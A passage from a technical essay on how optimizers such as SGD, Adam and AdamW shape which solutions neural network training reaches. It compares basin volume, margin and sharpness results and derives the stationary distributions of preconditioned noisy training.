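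The constants that drop out of this argument can also be very large. Suppose two bowls in 1,000 dimensions differ only in that one is twice as wide as the other in every direction. Both have λ = 500, but the wider one has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) times the volume. In the free energy formula, this difference is part of the bounded remainder. It becomes negligible compared with a gap in λ only when n is large enough, and it never disappears between solutions with equal λ.

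### The basin volume hypothesis

Scherlis and Belrose therefore work with the volume itself at realistic tolerances, rather than only its exponent in the limit. Their *basin volume hypothesis* is that training reaches each separate region with probability proportional to its volume.

Proponents of this view don't claim that training samples exactly from the posterior within a region, and a simple valley shows why. Suppose the loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the starting weights have a spread of 1 in both. Under noiseless gradient descent with tiny steps, the spread in a direction of curvature h after time t is $e^{-ht}$. At t = 1, the spread is about 8,100 times smaller in the steep direction. Under the posterior, it would be only √10, or about 3, times smaller. Suitable added noise would correct this, but real batch noise does not, because it is stronger in steep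 directions. This doesn't change the probability of ending in this valley rather than another.

Scherlis and Belrose also give a formula that separates the effect of volume from that of training. If A and B are two regions with low training loss, and $\mu_0$ is the initialisation distribution, then

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}+\log\frac{\bar f(A)}{\bar f(B)}$$

The first term on the right compares volumes. In the second, the density term, $\bar f$ is the average factor by which training has raised the density of runs in a region since the start. Under the basin volume hypothesis, the density term is zero. A looser version only requires it to be smaller than the volume term. Any difference between SGD and Adam has to appear in the density term.

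In the earlier example with one weight, the wide stretch had four times the volume of the narrow one but received only 40 per cent of the runs. Training multiplied the density by 2 in the wide stretch and by 12 in the narrow one. This sixfold difference in density outweighs the fourfold difference in volume, so even the looser hypothesis fails in this example. With the same density ratio, it would easily hold if the volumes differed by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰.

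In this hypothesis, "volume" means the volume of the low-loss region itself. If it meant the volume of the region's basin of attraction, the hypothesis would be almost trivial, because under noiseless training the probability of ending in a region is exactly the probability of starting in its basin, whatever the optimizer.

Scherlis and Belrose expect the initialisation not to favour some basins over others, but do not prove this. Since SGD and Adam start from the same distribution, such an initialisation could make the same regions likely under both optimisers, even when they take the same starting point to different regions. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the set of starting points that leads to a given behaviour, which would test the hypothesis directly.

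### Adam as an approximate natural gradient

They also conjecture about why adaptive optimizers often generalise worse than SGD. The conjecture involves *natural gradient descent*, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how much the network's output probabilities change when the weights move slightly. Natural gradient descent therefore takes long steps where the outputs respond weakly to the weights and short steps where they respond strongly, so it moves at an even pace through the space of functions rather than the space of weights.

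Simple functions take up large volumes of weight space because their weights can move a long way without changing the outputs much. A method that measures distance by changes in output reduces this advantage. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam does this too, because it approximates natural gradient descent. They place natural gradient descent at one extreme, saying that it lowers the loss very efficiently but generalises badly. They place sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for flat regions, on the other side of SGD.

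Even exact natural gradient descent would keep some of the architecture's bias, because it would still start from random weights, which already compute simple functions in most standard architectures. Adam also approximates natural gradient descent poorly. To compare how far one step of each moves an output f, suppose f depends on one weight with slope s. The gradient of the loss with respect to that weight is sL′, where L′ is the slope of the loss with respect to f, and the Fisher information is proportional to s².

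| Method | Change in the weight | Change in the output | Ratio of output changes, s = 10 against s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | α s L′ | α s² L′ | 10,000 |
| Adam, steady gradients | α | α s | 100 |
| Natural gradient | α L′ / s | α L′ | 1 |

The table gives sizes and ignores signs. Natural gradient descent divides the gradient by s², which cancels the slope's effect on the output. Adam divides the gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient, which removes only one factor of s. On a logarithmic scale, this puts Adam halfway between SGD and natural gradient descent.

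Adam's preconditioner is also diagonal, so it doesn't account for how weights act together. Suppose 1,000 weights affect an output only through their sum. Natural gradient descent, computed with the pseudo-inverse because the Fisher matrix is singular here, divides the correction among them. A method that uses only the diagonal corrects each weight as if it were the only one, and moves the output 1,000 times too far. Adam likewise gives each of the 1,000 weights a full-sized step. Outputs that depend on many weights in this way therefore still move faster under Adam than outputs that depend on a single weight. This kind of redundancy is one reason some functions have such large volumes, so they keep part of their advantage under Adam.

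Adam's running average also differs from the Fisher matrix because Adam averages the gradient over a batch before squaring it, and computes that gradient with the labels in the data. The Fisher matrix averages over single examples, with labels drawn from the network's own predictions.

The conjecture is therefore reasonable about the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size. Adam reduces the difference in how fast sensitive and insensitive weights change, but this need not change where training ends. Scherlis and Belrose did not compare optimizers to test the conjecture. If it is right, networks trained to the same loss should end in smaller regions under Adam than under SGD, and in even smaller regions under a closer approximation to natural gradient descent.

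## The view that the optimizer selects the solution

Researchers who hold either of the previous two views start from the sizes of regions in weight space and ask how much the optimizer disturbs the outcome. Others start from the optimizer's update rule and work out which of the many possible solutions it reaches. They have proved that, in simple models, gradient descent and Adam can reach different solutions from the same starting point. On this view, training is more like applying a rule that picks one solution than drawing at random from all the solutions that fit, and the rule depends on the optimizer.

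### A task on which SGD generalises and Adam does not

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) constructs a task on which SGD and Adam both fit the training data perfectly but only SGD generalises. A linear model predicts a label of +1 or −1 from the sign of a weighted sum of the features. Positive labels are slightly more common. Training minimises the squared difference between the weighted sum and the label.

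Feature 1 equals the label, so it is enough to classify every example. Features 2 and 3 equal 1 for every example. Each positive example also has one private feature, and each negative example has five. A private feature equals 1 for its own example and 0 for all others, so it helps to fit the training set but is useless on new examples.

There are more features than training examples, so infinitely many weight vectors fit exactly. If SGD starts from zero weights, it can only reach combinations of the training examples, and the only such combination that fits exactly is the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. With six positive and four negative examples, the first gradient has size 10 for feature 1, size 2 for features 2 and 3, and size 1 for each private feature. SGD moves the weights in those proportions, so the useful feature gets most of the change. Adam divides each coordinate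 of the gradient by its own size, so it moves all the weights equally far.

After Adam's first step, the total is equally large on every training example and has the correct sign. The errors therefore stay equal, the gradient keeps its proportions, and Adam goes on moving all the weights equally until the fit is exact. The two solutions are:

| | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on feature 1 | 0.756 | 0.25 |
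| Weight on features 2 and 3 | 0.087 | 0.25 |
| Weight on private features of positive examples | 0.070 | 0.25 |
| Weight on private features of negative examples | −0.084 | −0.25 |
| Output for a new positive example | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Output for a new negative example | −0.58 | 0.25 |

Adam labels every new example positive. If just over half the labels are positive, it is wrong almost half the time, while SGD makes no mistakes. Wilson and colleagues prove that AdaGrad and RMSProp, two other optimizers that rescale each coordinate, fail in the same way.

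They also compared the optimizers on four tasks with real data. On small photographs, SGD had a test error of 7.65 per cent and the best adaptive method, RMSProp, had 9.60 per cent. The gap was much smaller in sentence parsing, where the best scores were 91.24 for SGD and 91.11 for Adam. Wilson and colleagues advised practitioners to reconsider adaptive methods, but most developers of language models kept using them.

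### Margins in two norms

In the table, SGD's solution has the smaller sum of squared weights (0.76 against 1.81), while Adam's has the smaller largest weight (0.25 against 0.76). A similar contrast appears in classification with the logistic loss, which falls towards zero as a model becomes more confident but never reaches it. If some linear model gets every training label right, the data are *separable*, and training can always lower the loss further by making the weights larger. The weights then grow without limit, and the classifier depends only on their direction. Researchers describe that direction by its *margin*:

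$$\gamma(w)=\min_i\frac{y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The margin on example i is the model's output, counted as positive if it is on the correct side, divided by the size of the weight vector. That size can be measured by either the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or the maximum norm (the largest absolute weight). Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin, and later work extended this to SGD. Zhang, Zou and Cao proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) that Adam converges to the direction with the largest margin in the maximum norm.

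Suppose a training set has only two examples, (3, 1) with a positive label and (−3, −1) with a negative one. Every gradient lies along (3, 1), so gradient descent from zero weights moves in that direction, which has the largest Euclidean margin. Adam makes the two coordinates of each update equal, so it moves along (1, 1), which has the largest maximum-norm margin. Both classifiers label the training examples correctly, but they assign opposite labels to the new point (1, −2), where gradient descent gives 3 − 2 = 1 and Adam gives 1 − 2 = −1.

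The theorem about Adam assumes a linear model, separable data, full-batch gradients and a β₁ no larger than β₂. The step sizes must shrink to zero but sum to infinity. Every coordinate of the first gradient must be nonzero, and Adam's constant ε must be zero. If only one direction has the largest margin, training converges to it from any starting point that meets these conditions. The optimizer distribution then puts all its probability on one classifier, whereas a Bayesian posterior would spread over many classifiers that fit the data.

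### How ε and batch size change Adam's limit

Setting ε to zero matters because gradients shrink as training continues. Once they are far below a positive ε, Adam divides every coordinate by nearly the same constant. It then behaves like gradient descent with momentum, and Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that it ends at the largest Euclidean margin.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long this takes for full-batch Adam with a small fixed ε. They let the step size shrink as $t^{-a}$. For a between 1/3 and 1, Adam's updates come to resemble ordinary gradient steps after a number of steps proportional to

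$$\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

At that point the classifier still nearly maximises the maximum-norm margin. The number of steps it needs to move substantially closer to the largest Euclidean margin grows as a power of 1/ε. With a = 1/2 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the updates change after some multiple of about 340 steps, while the classifier takes some power of 10⁸ steps to change, and the theory does not give the exact power. The classifier changes later because the weight vector is already long when the updates change, and gradient descent then moves too slowly to turn it quickly. In this setting, the maximum norm is therefore the better guide to runs of realistic length.

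Reducing the batch size to one can remove this effect. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam without ε, using one example per step. Adam then averages the squared gradients of single examples, which is different from squaring the average gradient. In the training set (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), all features within an example have the same magnitude, so each example's gradient is equally large in every coordinate. Adam therefore divides all the coordinates by the same number and no longer favours any of them.

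Baek and colleagues prove that, on data of this kind and with a suitable schedule of step sizes, one-example Adam converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin if its loss goes to zero. Full-batch Adam converges to the direction with the largest maximum-norm margin on the same data. On other data, one-example Adam can end at a direction that maximises neither margin. Signum, which steps along the signs of the averaged gradient, keeps the maximum-norm bias at any batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1. Developers use batches between one example and the whole dataset, so even for linear models, these results don't support a general claim that Adam maximises the maximum-norm margin.

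### AdamW and the largest weight

With weight decay, the weights no longer grow without limit. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, analysed full-batch AdamW on any loss with a continuous gradient, which includes the losses of many nonlinear networks. They assume that β₁ is no larger than β₂ and that the step size never increases but has an infinite sum. If the weights converge at all, they converge to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker, or KKT, conditions) for minimising the loss under the constraint

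$$\max_j|\theta_j|\le\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The bound follows from the update rule. While a gradient holds steady, Adam moves the weight by α at each step and weight decay shrinks it by αλ|θ|. The two effects cancel when |θ| = 1/λ, which is 10 for the typical λ of 0.1. SGD has no such fixed bound, because its steps grow with the gradient.

For a convex loss, AdamW's limit is the point in this box with the lowest loss. In the example with two training points, that point is the corner (10, 10), which lies in the direction Adam follows without weight decay. This theorem also leaves out ε. The gradients at the corner would be only about 10⁻¹⁷, so with ε = 10⁻⁸ the gradient step would be far too small to hold the weights there against weight decay. With ε included, the gradient step and weight decay balance at about (5.5, 2.9), whose direction is between Adam's and gradient descent's.

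If a network can reach its minimum loss inside the box, the theorem does not determine which of the solutions that fit the training data AdamW will reach, because every point inside the box where the gradient is zero satisfies the conditions.

### Sharpness among equally good solutions

In *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (November 2025), Li, Wen and Lyu study which solution training reaches when many fit equally well. They assume that the minimisers form a connected surface in weight space. After training reaches the surface, gradient noise keeps pushing the weights off it, which causes a slow drift along it. The direction of the drift depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose diagonal entry $H_{jj}$ gives the curvature along weight j.

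Their clearest result applies when training adds fresh random errors to the labels at every step, which makes the noise variance in each coordinate proportional to the curvature there. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a diagonal Hessian. Suppose the noise in a coordinate with curvature h has variance κh, and the optimizer multiplies the gradient by s. The noise pushes the weight away from the minimum and the gradient pulls it back, and with a small step size α the two balance when the weight's variance is ακs/2. This jitter raises the average loss by h/2 times the variance, so the weights drift towards lower curvature, in the direction

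$$-\sum_j s_j\,\nabla H_{jj}$$

SGD has s = 1 everywhere, so the drift lowers the plain sum of the curvatures. Adam divides by the root-mean-square gradient, so s is proportional to $1/\sqrt{H_{jj}}$. Since $\nabla H_{jj}/\sqrt{H_{jj}}=2\nabla\sqrt{H_{jj}}$, Adam lowers the sum of the square roots:

$$\text{SGD: }\sum_j H_{jj}\qquad\qquad\text{Adam: }\sum_j\sqrt{H_{jj}}$$

Suppose two minimisers have Hessians with diagonals (4, 0) and (1.5, 1.5). The diagonal entries sum to 4 and 3, so SGD favours the second minimiser. Their square roots sum to 2 and about 2.45, so Adam favours the first. Adam can therefore favour a minimiser with high curvature in a few weights if the others have almost none. But the theorem for Adam only describes where the drift can stop, so it does not guarantee that Adam would move from one of these minimisers to the other.

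Adam's measure also depends on which directions in weight space count as individual weights. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the Hessian with diagonal (4, 0) has diagonal (2, 2) and nonzero off-diagonal entries. The diagonal still sums to 4, but the sum of its square roots rises to about 2.83. The other Hessian, if it has no off-diagonal entries, stays the same, so Adam would now favour the same minimiser as SGD.

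The experiments fit this dependence. Li and colleagues trained a model to recover 10,000 coefficients, only 50 of them nonzero, writing each coefficient as $u^2-v^2$. SGD's measure then amounts to the sum of the absolute coefficients, while Adam's amounts to the sum of their square roots, which penalises many small coefficients more heavily. Adam's test loss dropped abruptly towards zero at about 420 training examples, while SGD's fell more gradually. Adam did worse than SGD at recovering a low-rank matrix as a product of several matrices. A low-rank matrix need not have many zero entries, so a bias tied to individual weights is less useful for recovering it.

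Li and colleagues also varied the power to which the optimizer raises the running average before dividing by it. A power of 0 gives SGD with momentum, and 1/2 gives Adam. Even a small positive power produced the abrupt recovery. This suggests that the preconditioner causes the recovery, but it is weaker evidence for the sharpness explanation, because at small powers the sharpness measure is almost the same as SGD's.

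The analysis holds only near the minimisers and leaves out weight decay. The drift takes on the order of 1/α² steps, where α is the step size, or about a million steps when α is 0.001. The analysis also assumes that 1 − β₂ is comparable to α², but under Adam's original default settings 1 − β₂ is a thousand times larger than α². The result also requires gradient noise. Li and colleagues contrast it with earlier work by Cattaneo and colleagues, who argued that full-batch Adam with a constant step size moves towards sharper solutions when β₁ is less than β₂.

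### Choosing an optimizer for its bias

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers judge optimizers too much by speed and should also design them to produce solutions with particular properties. An architecture determines which functions a network can express, but the optimizer helps determine which of them training can reach. For example, recurrent networks can in principle carry out any computation, but gradient descent may be unable to reach some computations because the gradients vanish on the way to them.

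In one of their examples, they studied forgetting by training a small network on three versions of the handwritten digits in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, whose preconditioner has off-diagonal entries and can account for how weights act together. They started all three from the same weights and tuned each separately. After the last task, the network trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy across the three, and its internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. In another test, the network learned two digits at a time. With Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

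The other example is a preconditioner that multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's own size. If the power is 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights tend to stay small, and developers can delete many of them with little loss of accuracy. An earlier method, Powerpropagation, gets this effect by changing the network instead. One version replaces each weight θ with φ|φ| and trains φ. In small steps, gradient descent on φ moves θ at 4|θ| times the usual rate, so the two methods are equivalent apart from a constant factor.

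Pascanu and colleagues accept that changing the network may achieve whatever changing the optimizer can. This brings their position closer to the architecture view. When a preconditioner is equivalent to a change in how the network is parameterized, its bias appears in the parameter-function map and therefore in the function prior. This does not hold exactly for Adam, whose preconditioner changes during training. Pascanu and colleagues argue that designing optimizers for their biases is still worthwhile, partly because developers fine-tuning an existing model often can't change its architecture but can change the optimizer. They describe their small examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

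### Whether these are second-order effects

Someone who holds the architecture view can accept all these theorems and still regard the optimizer as secondary. Most of the proofs concern linear models or the last stage of training, and the experiments behind the sharpness result use very simple models. In deep networks, the enormous differences in volume that Mingard and colleagues found could counteract the optimizer's bias. Linear regression has no such differences, because every weight vector computes a different function. Even someone who holds the architecture view would therefore expect the optimizer to matter in linear regression, which is the setting of the example that Wilson and colleagues constructed.

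Both views could also be right about different stages of training. Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their runs when training error reached zero, whereas the margin theorems describe what happens as training continues forever, and the sharpness drift begins only near the minimisers. But timing can't explain every difference, because SGD and Adam move in different directions from the first step in the constructed task and in the example with two training points.

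The size of the optimizer's effect depends on what we measure. On the small photographs, SGD and RMSProp differed in accuracy by only about two percentage points, so the optimizer's influence on accuracy was clearly secondary. Pascanu and colleagues are more interested in properties such as sparsity and forgetting, which test accuracy on a single task does not measure. An architecture with a strong bias towards simple functions could keep accuracy within a few points under any common optimizer, while these properties still depended on which optimizer was used.

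## What preconditioning does to the distribution of training outcomes

Training runs end in different places because they start from different random weights and draw random batches. A preconditioner changes how both kinds of randomness affect the outcome. For losses with one or two weights, we can calculate the effect exactly, and it depends on the source of the randomness.

### Volume under fixed and varying rescaling

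A preconditioner P leaves the low-loss regions where they are, so their volumes can change only in the stretched coordinates in which the preconditioned optimizer becomes ordinary gradient descent. For a fixed P these are u = P^{-1/2}w, and every region R obeys

$$\mathrm{vol}_u(R)=\frac{\mathrm{vol}_w(R)}{\sqrt{\det P}}$$

The factor is the same for all regions, so if one region is a million times larger than another in w, it is also a million times larger in u. Scherlis and Belrose use this fact when they stretch weight space to measure a region. They choose a P with determinant 1 so that the volume doesn't change.

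Volume weighted by a Gaussian prior behaves the same way, provided we stretch the Gaussian along with the weights. Smith and Le (2017) point out in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that rescaling the weights can make a minimum look as sharp as we like, but the Bayesian weight of the minimum depends on the ratio of its curvature to the strength of the L2 penalty. This ratio stays the same because rescaling changes both by the same factor, whereas keeping the old penalty after stretching the weights would change the model.

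A preconditioner that varies across weight space can change relative volumes. In the earlier example of a network with a single weight, the loss is zero from 1 to 3 and from 8 to 8.5, so the first interval has 80 per cent of the zero-loss length. If P = 1/w², steps shrink as the weight grows. The stretched coordinate then satisfies du = dw/√P = w dw, which gives u = w²/2. In u, the first interval has length 4 and the second 4.125, so a uniform draw from the zero-loss set lands in the first interval 49 per cent of the time.

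Neither calculation says where training ends. For that we need to know how the optimizer moves and what noise acts on it.

### Langevin dynamics with a preconditioner

Write η for the step size and z for a fresh standard normal draw at every step. With a preconditioner, the update in Langevin dynamics is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta P\,\nabla L(w_t)+\sqrt{2\eta TP}\;z_t$$

The constant T is the *temperature*. If the steps are small, the stationary distribution is proportional to e^{−L/T} for any fixed P. When L is the average loss over n examples, with the prior included as a penalty, T = 1/n gives the Bayesian posterior.

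A valley with curvature H shows why P drops out. Each step adds 2ηTP to the variance V of the weight, and the pull towards the bottom removes about 2ηPHV. These balance when V = T/H. Doubling P doubles both the pull and the variance of the noise, so the process reaches the same distribution sooner.

This cancellation fails when P depends on w. For one weight with stationary density p(w), the downhill drift must exactly offset the spreading caused by the noise:

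$$P L' p+T\,(Pp)'=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad p(w)\propto\frac{e^{-L(w)/T}}{P(w)}$$

This balance is a case of the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a cloud of randomly moving points spreads. *Adaptive Inertia* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies the same equation to SGD. The factor 1/P appears because the process spends more time where its steps are short. With P = 1/w² and a low temperature, the wide stretch's share of the probability in the example falls from 80 per cent to 20. The uncorrected process weights each point by 1/P, whereas stretching the coordinate weights it by 1/√P, so the distortion is larger than the change in volume alone.

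Adding ηTP′(w) to each step restores the density e^{−L/T}. With many weights, the correction to weight i is ηT times the sum over j of ∂P_ij/∂w_j. Adam has no such term. It takes shorter steps where gradients are noisy, which tends to be where the loss curves steeply, so adding Langevin noise to an Adam-like rule without the correction would oversample sharp regions. Even the correction would not restore the density for Adam itself, because Adam's preconditioner depends on past gradients as well as the current weights.

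Minibatch noise also affects practical Langevin samplers. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, show that SGLD with a constant step size overestimates the posterior variance, because the minibatch noise is added to the artificial noise. Smaller steps reduce the error but slow the sampler.

### Why minibatch noise gives a different distribution

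Ordinary training has no artificial noise. Its noise comes from the batches and passes through the preconditioner along with the gradient. If the batch gradient has noise variance C, each step adds η²P²C to the variance of the weight, where matched Langevin noise would add 2ηTP. The pull towards the minimum still removes about 2ηPHV, so the variance settles at

$$V=\frac{\eta P C}{2H}$$

P no longer cancels. For SGD, where P = 1, this is the variance that Mandt and colleagues derive by treating the noisy updates as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process (random motion with a pull towards a centre).

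The result now depends on how the noise varies with curvature. Near a minimum, with the usual log loss, the covariance of single-example gradients and the Hessian H both approximate the Fisher information matrix, so the noise covariance C is roughly H/B for batches of size B. Xie and colleagues found that this approximately held in three-layer networks for handwritten digits, with both trained and random weights.

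When the gradient-noise covariance C is proportional to the Hessian H, SGD's variance is the same in every direction. Adam divides by the root-mean-square gradient, which is mostly noise near a minimum, so its preconditioner P is about 1/√C and its variance is proportional to H^{−1/2}. The posterior variance is 1/(nH), where n is the number of training examples. If one direction has curvature 100 and another has curvature 1, their variances are in the ratio 1:1 under SGD, 1:10 under Adam and 1:100 under the posterior.

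Mandt and colleagues asked which preconditioner brings the stationary distribution closest to the posterior, measuring the difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The best choice is

$$\eta P=\frac{2}{n}\,C^{-1}$$

Substituting it into the formula for V gives 1/(nH), exactly the posterior variance. It is also the choice for which batch noise has the size that Langevin dynamics requires. They also derive the best constant step size for SGD and for a preconditioner that divides by the square root of the noise variance, as Adam roughly does. Applying their formulas to the two curvatures gives these variances, in units of 1/n:

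| | Curvature 100 | Curvature 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.010 | 1.00 | 1:100 |
| SGD | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1:1 |
| Dividing by the root of the noise variance | 0.018 | 0.18 | 1:10 |
| Dividing by the noise variance | 0.010 | 1.00 | 1:100 |

Even with its best step size, SGD produces a distribution that is twice as wide as the posterior in the steep direction and 50 times narrower in the flat one. The Adam-like rule's distribution is also nearly twice as wide in the steep direction, but only 5.5 times narrower in the flat one. So within a single valley, Adam resembles a Bayesian sampler more closely than SGD does.

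That result seems to conflict with Scherlis and Belrose's conjecture that adaptive methods give up some of the advantage of large volumes. The conflict is clearest for natural gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the Fisher matrix. Because this matrix is roughly the noise variance, batch noise with the right step size reproduces the posterior around a minimum, yet Scherlis and Belrose expect the method to generalise badly. The two claims could both be true, because Mandt and colleagues describe how the weights spread around one minimum, while the conjecture is about which minimum training reaches.

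The local calculation also makes the strong assumptions that the noise is Gaussian with constant covariance, the loss is quadratic and curves upwards in every direction, and the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion. The predicted covariances closely matched the measured ones on a linear regression for wine quality. For a neural network, matching the posterior exactly would require preconditioning with the full inverse of the noise covariance matrix, which has an entry for every pair of weights. Mandt and colleagues call this impractical in high dimensions. The best diagonal preconditioner divides each weight's gradient by that weight's noise variance, but ignores the correlations between weights.

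Developers also choose step sizes for speed and accuracy, not to match a posterior. For example, with 50,000 training examples, batches of 100 and a step size of 0.1, SGD's variance in a direction of curvature 1 is 0.0005, 25 times the posterior variance of 0.00002. Momentum changes the scale of the distribution but not its shape, as Mandt and colleagues prove for SGD.

### Random starts without noise

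The other source of randomness is the starting weights. We can isolate it with a model that has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and one training example, which requires 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. The starting weights (a, b) are independent standard normal draws, and training follows the full gradient in tiny steps until the fit is exact. The initial error is r = 5 − 2a − b.

The gradient always lies along (2, 1), so gradient descent ends at

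$$(a,b)+\frac{r}{5}\,(2,1)$$

Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss. Both components of the gradient have the same sign here, so it ends at

$$(a,b)+\frac{r}{3}\,(1,1)$$

Adam with ε set to zero also moves both weights equally, so if it converges, it ends at the same point as sign descent. Since r is 5 on average, gradient descent's outcomes centre on (2, 1) and sign descent's on (5/3, 5/3).

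The Bayesian posterior is the starting distribution restricted to weights that satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. Gradient descent samples this posterior exactly, because it brings 2w₁ + w₂ to 5 and leaves w₁ − 2w₂ unchanged. The two combinations are independent under the starting distribution, so conditioning on the first doesn't change the distribution of the second.

Sign descent leaves a − b unchanged, but a − b is correlated with 2a + b, so w₁ − w₂ averages 1 under the posterior and still averages 0 after sign descent. The second weight ends up larger than the first in about 23 per cent of gradient-descent runs and in half of sign-descent runs. Sign descent's outcomes are also slightly more spread out along the line of solutions, with a variance of 10/9 instead of 1. The posterior is centred on the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, and sign descent's outcomes are centred on the one with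 the smallest maximum norm, as the margin theorems would lead us to expect.

Changing the starting distribution can restore exact posterior sampling, but for a different prior. In this example, sign descent follows the same path as gradient descent with the fixed preconditioner P = diag(1/2, 1), which turns (2, 1) into (1, 1). If the starting weights have covariance P, then a − b is independent of 2a + b, and sign descent samples exactly from the posterior for a prior with half the original variance on the first weight. Similarly, for any linear model, gradient descent with fixed preconditioner P that starts from w₀ ~ N(0, P) samples the posterior for the prior N(0, P).

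This does not justify the Bayesian reading of Adam. The matching P depends on the coefficients 2 and 1, which come from the training example, so nobody could choose the starting distribution before seeing the data. P also changes during a real run. Ordinary SGD doesn't meet the condition exactly either, because it uses the same step size for all weights, while standard initialisation gives weights in wide layers smaller starting values. Even an exact match would not guarantee a Bayesian posterior for a deep network, because the network is not linear in its weights.

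In this example, training continues to an exact fit, so the only spread left is along the flat direction, where the gradient has no component. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier valley with curvatures 10 and 1, in which noiseless gradient descent failed to reproduce the posterior. There, training stopped while the loss was still above its minimum, and the spread along the steep direction had shrunk far more than it does in the posterior.

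### Stochastic differential equations for Adam

A real run combines a random start with batch noise. Stochastic differential equations (SDEs) approximate its small noisy steps by continuous random motion. Monzio Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, derive one for AdamW. Without ε, the correction for the early steps and a term that vanishes for small steps, it reads

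$$dw=-\frac{m}{\sqrt v}\,dt-\lambda w\,dt$$

$$dm=\rho_1(\nabla L-m)\,dt+\sqrt{\eta}\,\rho_1C^{1/2}\,dW$$

$$dv=\rho_2\big((\nabla L)^2+\mathrm{diag}\,C-v\big)\,dt$$

Here λ is the weight decay, dW is the random input, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are (1 − β₁)/η and (1 − β₂)/η. The equations describe each weight's value and Adam's two running averages for that weight. A stationary distribution for Adam is therefore a distribution over all three quantities, and the current weights alone do not determine how training continues.

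Close to a minimum the gradient is small and v settles at the noise variance, so Adam divides by √C, as the calculation of stationary variances assumed. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues obtain a variance of

$$V=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt C}{H+\lambda\sqrt C}$$

when the curvature and noise matrices are diagonal. With no weight decay this is η√C/(2H), in agreement with the simpler derivation. Weight decay puts a ceiling of η/(2λ) on the variance, or 0.005 for a step size of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1. It matters most in flat, noisy directions, where the variance could otherwise become very large.

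They also analyse SignSGD, a simplified relative of Adam that steps along the sign of each batch gradient. If the gradient of a weight is g and its noise has standard deviation σ, the average sign is erf(g/(σ√2)). When g is more than about 2.1σ, the sign is almost always right and the weight moves at constant speed. When g is below about 1.4σ, the average step is roughly 0.8g/σ, so SignSGD behaves like gradient descent with the preconditioner 1/σ. The regression example is therefore a better model of early training, and the stationary variances are a better model of the end.

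Their equations closely tracked the loss of the actual optimizers on several small networks, including a transformer trained on handwritten digits and a residual network trained on small photographs. On a simple loss with more than one valley, changing AdamW's β₁ and β₂ changed which valley it settled in but not its final loss within that valley. The posterior does not depend on β₁ or β₂, so if they also affected which region a large network settled in, training would depart from Bayesian sampling between regions.

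Other derivations make different assumptions. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) proves an approximation for Adam that holds after an initial period. Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues object that this approximation requires noise much larger than the gradient, and find that it is accurate mainly near minima. Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026), in *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, include batch noise in both of Adam's running averages and treat weight decay as an L2 penalty, which Adam's division then rescales.

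The guarantees behind the first two SDEs concern averages over many runs of a fixed length, so they do not establish that the optimizer and the equation share a stationary distribution in the limit of infinite time. In *Fokker-Planck analysis and invariant laws for a continuous-time stochastic model*, Nyström (2026) studies that limit for a system inspired by Adam. He proves that the system has exactly one stationary distribution if the loss is smooth and pulls the weights back when they move far away, and if one of two further conditions holds. The simpler condition is that the second running average adjusts less than four times as fast as the first. Adam's default settings easily meet it, since 1 − β₂ is 0.001 and 1 − β₁ is 0.1.

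Because the stationary distribution is unique, the starting weights stop mattering in the long run. Uniqueness does not make that distribution a posterior, and the variances above show that its shape differs from a posterior's even for a simple valley. Nyström also proves that convergence is exponentially fast under a further condition, but it can still be far too slow to matter if high barriers separate the valleys.

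### How long each optimizer stays in a minimum

If noise can carry the weights over the barriers between minima, the long-run share of each minimum depends on how long the weights stay there. In the theory that Kramers developed for chemical reactions, the average escape time τ grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the temperature. Matched Langevin noise has the same temperature everywhere. Batch noise has a temperature that depends on the valley, and comparing V = ηPC/(2H) with V = T/H gives T = ηPC/2. With C = H/B, the escape times from a valley with barrier ΔL are roughly

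$$\text{SGD: }\log\tau\approx\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta H}\qquad\qquad\text{Adam: }\log\tau\approx\frac{2\sqrt B\,\Delta L}{\eta\sqrt H}$$

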